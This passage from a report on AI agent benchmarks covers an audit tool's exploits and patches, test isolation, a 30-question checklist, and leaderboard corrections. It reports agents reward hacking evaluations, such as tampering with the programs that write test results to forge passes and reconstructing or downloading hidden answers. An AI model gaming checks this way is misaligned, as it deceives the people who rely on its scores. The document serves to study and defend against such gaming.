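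Patches can also penalise honest work. A genuine repair might need to change one of the blocked settings files. On MLE-bench, the defender changed the rules so that an entry had to beat the gold-medal threshold, not just equal it. In one competition, the only one the new exploit missed, the threshold was a perfect score, so no entry could win gold any more.

### Why isolation matters more than patches

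Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the data the grader reads came from a container, process or user account separate from the agent's. Without that separation, the agent can tamper with whatever the patch adds.

On Terminal-Bench, the defender marked the start and end of the test results with a secret code so that an agent could not add false results from outside. But the agent still had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran and could tamper with the programs that wrote the results, so the false results then appeared between the genuine markers. Wang and colleagues concluded that the tests should run in a separate, newly built container.

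On SWE-bench Pro, which sets the same kind of task as SWE-bench Verified, the defender cut off the network, protected the harness's files from changes and moved the reading of results to a computer outside the container. The new exploit passed none of the 465 tasks in languages other than Python, but it still passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks, or 64%. It could do so because the tests ran alongside the agent's code and the outside computer accepted the results they printed. A benchmark that tests code has to run that code somewhere, so separating the code completely from the scoring is difficult.

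Isolation also doesn't help when the answers are public. For instance, after MLE-bench's private answers were removed from the agent's container, an agent still reconstructed them from public data.

### Three rounds on the four better benchmarks

The team repeatedly attacked and patched the four benchmarks where the first patches had worked best. After three rounds, the hack rate was below 10% on all four, and zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The paper's summary gives the starting rate as near 100%, although AgentBench started at 33.2%.

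A rate just below 10% can still affect rankings. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were only 3.6 points apart, so an agent that exploited even half of such a weakness could move from tenth to first.

A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no exploit. The attacker and defender both ran on Claude Code, so they may have had the same blind spots. The defender also repaired only what this attacker had found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that auditing a large benchmark can be expensive and that BenchJack is only as good as the coding agent behind it. Maintainers would therefore need to repeat the audit when better models appear and whenever they change the harness.

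### The 30-question checklist

The team also turned its findings into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for people who design benchmarks:

| Category | Questions | What a designer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Scoring runs outside the agent's container, and the agent cannot read the answers or change the tests |
| Input handling | 4 | The harness never runs the agent's text as code, and rejects answers in the wrong format |
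| AI judges | 5 | The judge can tell the agent's answer from its own instructions, and fixed rules back up its verdict where possible |
| Scoring | 5 | Loose text matches do not earn credit, and crashed tasks still count in the total |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Every type of task gets a real check |
| Permissions | 5 | The agent has only the powers and internet access that the task needs |
| Attack tests | 2 | Someone has reviewed the scoring code as an attacker would, and has attacked the whole system |

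One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that submits empty answers. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring has a flaw. This check would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench, where an agent that did nothing scored 38%.

The checklist covers security, so a benchmark could pass it and still have bad tasks. It would not have caught the hidden requirements that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro's tests. The 2025 checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers task quality more fully.

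### What maintainers changed after April 2026

Terminal-Bench made the clearest change. Since version 3.0, released in July, the agent has worked in one container and the tests have run in another, according to Terminal-Bench's announcement. The harness copies the agent's finished files across when the run ends. This is close to the change Wang and colleagues recommended, though the announcement does not mention them. According to the announcement, separation prevents "many" kinds of reward hacking, so others may still work. Before the maintainers accept a task, they also run an agent that tries to cheat on it.

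Agents on version 3.0 can still use the internet. The maintainers tell the agents not to look for solutions to the tasks and call this instruction "surprisingly effective", but give no figure. Kouremetis's results on hacking tasks suggest that such instructions help but do not solve the problem.

The new version has different tasks, so it did not correct old scores. Future corrections should be easier, because the harness keeps the agent's finished files and the maintainers can regrade them. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a change in the second part of the version number means that users should regrade old runs, for instance because the maintainers have closed a route to reward hacking. Old results still stand after a change in the third part. Regrading would not expose an answer copied from the web, though, because the copied answer may be correct.

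The maintainers did correct some entries on the older 2.0 leaderboard. An undated notice, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, says they removed the agent OB-1 because its developer had stored encrypted solutions inside it. They also removed another agent, Pilot, whose developer had uploaded the tests with it and said this was an accident. They changed scores to zero for the runs in which a third agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions. Submitters must now provide transcripts for every passing run. An AI judge reads the transcripts, and submitters can challenge its findings.

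A revised version of SWE-bench Pro gives a better idea of what a full rerun might change. Vaughan (2026) reports in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* that one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points once the leaks were closed. Cursor measured a drop of about the same size for its own model when it blocked known fixes.

Wang and colleagues describe their patches as "merged or proposed" without saying which ones the benchmarks' maintainers accepted. No maintainer appears to have rerun an entire old leaderboard because of the Berkeley results, so most scores in earlier launch announcements remain unchanged.

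### What other remedies catch and cost

Several other remedies address problems that isolation leaves open:

| Remedy | What it catches best | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harness with transcript review | Unequal test conditions and visible cheating | Faulty tests, and cheating that reviewers overlook | Computing and reviewers' time |
| Hidden tasks | Memorised or published answers | Attacks on the harness | A steady supply of new tasks |
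| Publicly funded evaluators | Selective reporting by sellers | Flaws in the benchmarks they use | Public money |
| New expert-made tests | High scores on tasks unlike real work | Flaws that nobody has found yet | Experts' time and long test runs |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the largest example of the first remedy. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks through one harness. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The same number of runs would cost about $577,000 with a newer model, Fable 5.2, at the $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis measured on its own tests.

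Kapoor and colleagues then used an AI tool to review the transcripts from four of the benchmarks. They found agents that had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that a scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks had leaked data that invalidated its results, and they excluded it after paying for the runs. A table of scores would have shown neither problem. But the review did not cover GAIA or the leaderboard's small version of SWE-bench Verified, and the Berkeley team had broken both GAIA and the full SWE-bench Verified.

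AI reviewers need testing too. The developers of Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, have published 1,000 labelled transcripts for testing them. In 842 of these, the agent or its developer had cheated, so a reviewer that flagged every transcript would look accurate. Cheating is much rarer in many real tests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a reviewer catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. A person would then have to separate the 9 real cases from about 50 false alarms.

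*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,490 tasks based on work that professionals had already completed, such as laying out a circuit board or parsing a company's accounts. More than 250 experts contributed. The Berkeley-led team released only 150 tasks, kept the rest hidden, and plans to replace the public ones over time. The agent can't see the answers, and most of the scoring follows fixed rules.

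In June, the best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its Codex scaffold, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, compared with 82% on Terminal-Bench. An investor who took the Terminal-Bench score as a measure of general professional work would have expected far too much. One run through the public tasks cost about $570 with that combination and about $2,400 with Fable 5 in Claude Code.

Agents have improved quickly since then. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9% on a revised set of 122 tasks. All 122 are public, so hidden tasks do not yet protect these standings. Hidden tasks wouldn't stop an attack on the harness, so the benchmark also needs the kind of audit the Berkeley team gave others.

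Tests like this are expensive to maintain, and Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private organisations will spend too little on them. They write a model's score as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*,

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic error, *ε* is chance error and *B* is the benchmark's validity. As models master the easier tasks, *B* falls and chance has more influence on the score. Leaked answers and gaming add to *ξ*, which no number of repeat runs can average away.

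If *V* is the benefit to society of a valid benchmark and *C* is the cost of investing an amount *I* in it, the best level of investment satisfies

*V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*).

A private producer receives only a share *α* of the benefit, so it stops investing when *α* times the left side equals the right side, which happens at a lower level of investment. This result follows from the assumption that *α* is less than 1, which is plausible because buyers and investors can read a leaderboard without paying for it. Esposito and Zhang recommend lasting public or partly public funding, with independent governance. They would keep the current tasks secret but publish the procedures for making and scoring them. Some of their evidence comes from micro1, a platform for expert labour that could gain from more spending on expert-made tests.

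Public evaluators such as CAISI in the US already exist. But the cheating Hamin and Edelman reported occurred in CAISI's own runs, so their findings do not verify any company's launch score. To verify one, a public evaluator would need the company's transcripts or would have to repeat the test under the same conditions.

The critics have interests too. The Berkeley team's warnings draw attention to BenchJack, and BenchJack co-author Dawn Song also worked on both the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI helps fund Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench's other sponsors include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models it ranks. These ties are a reason to check the results, and readers can check the Berkeley findings using the published exploits.

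### Questions to ask about a quoted score

A buyer or investor who sees a benchmark score can ask the company:

- Which version of the benchmark did you use? Harbor recommends that developers cite the exact version of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and compare scores only on the matching leaderboard.
- Who ran the test, and with what scaffold, effort setting and number of attempts? Did rival models have the same conditions?
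- Could the agent reach the scoring software, or find the answers online or in its workspace?
- Has anyone outside the company attacked this version of the harness, and what did an agent that did nothing score?
- Who read the transcripts of the passing runs, and what is the score without the passes that involved cheating?
- How does the model perform on hidden tasks, or on a sample of our own work?
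- Is the lead over the next model larger than chance would explain, and have customers paid more because of it?
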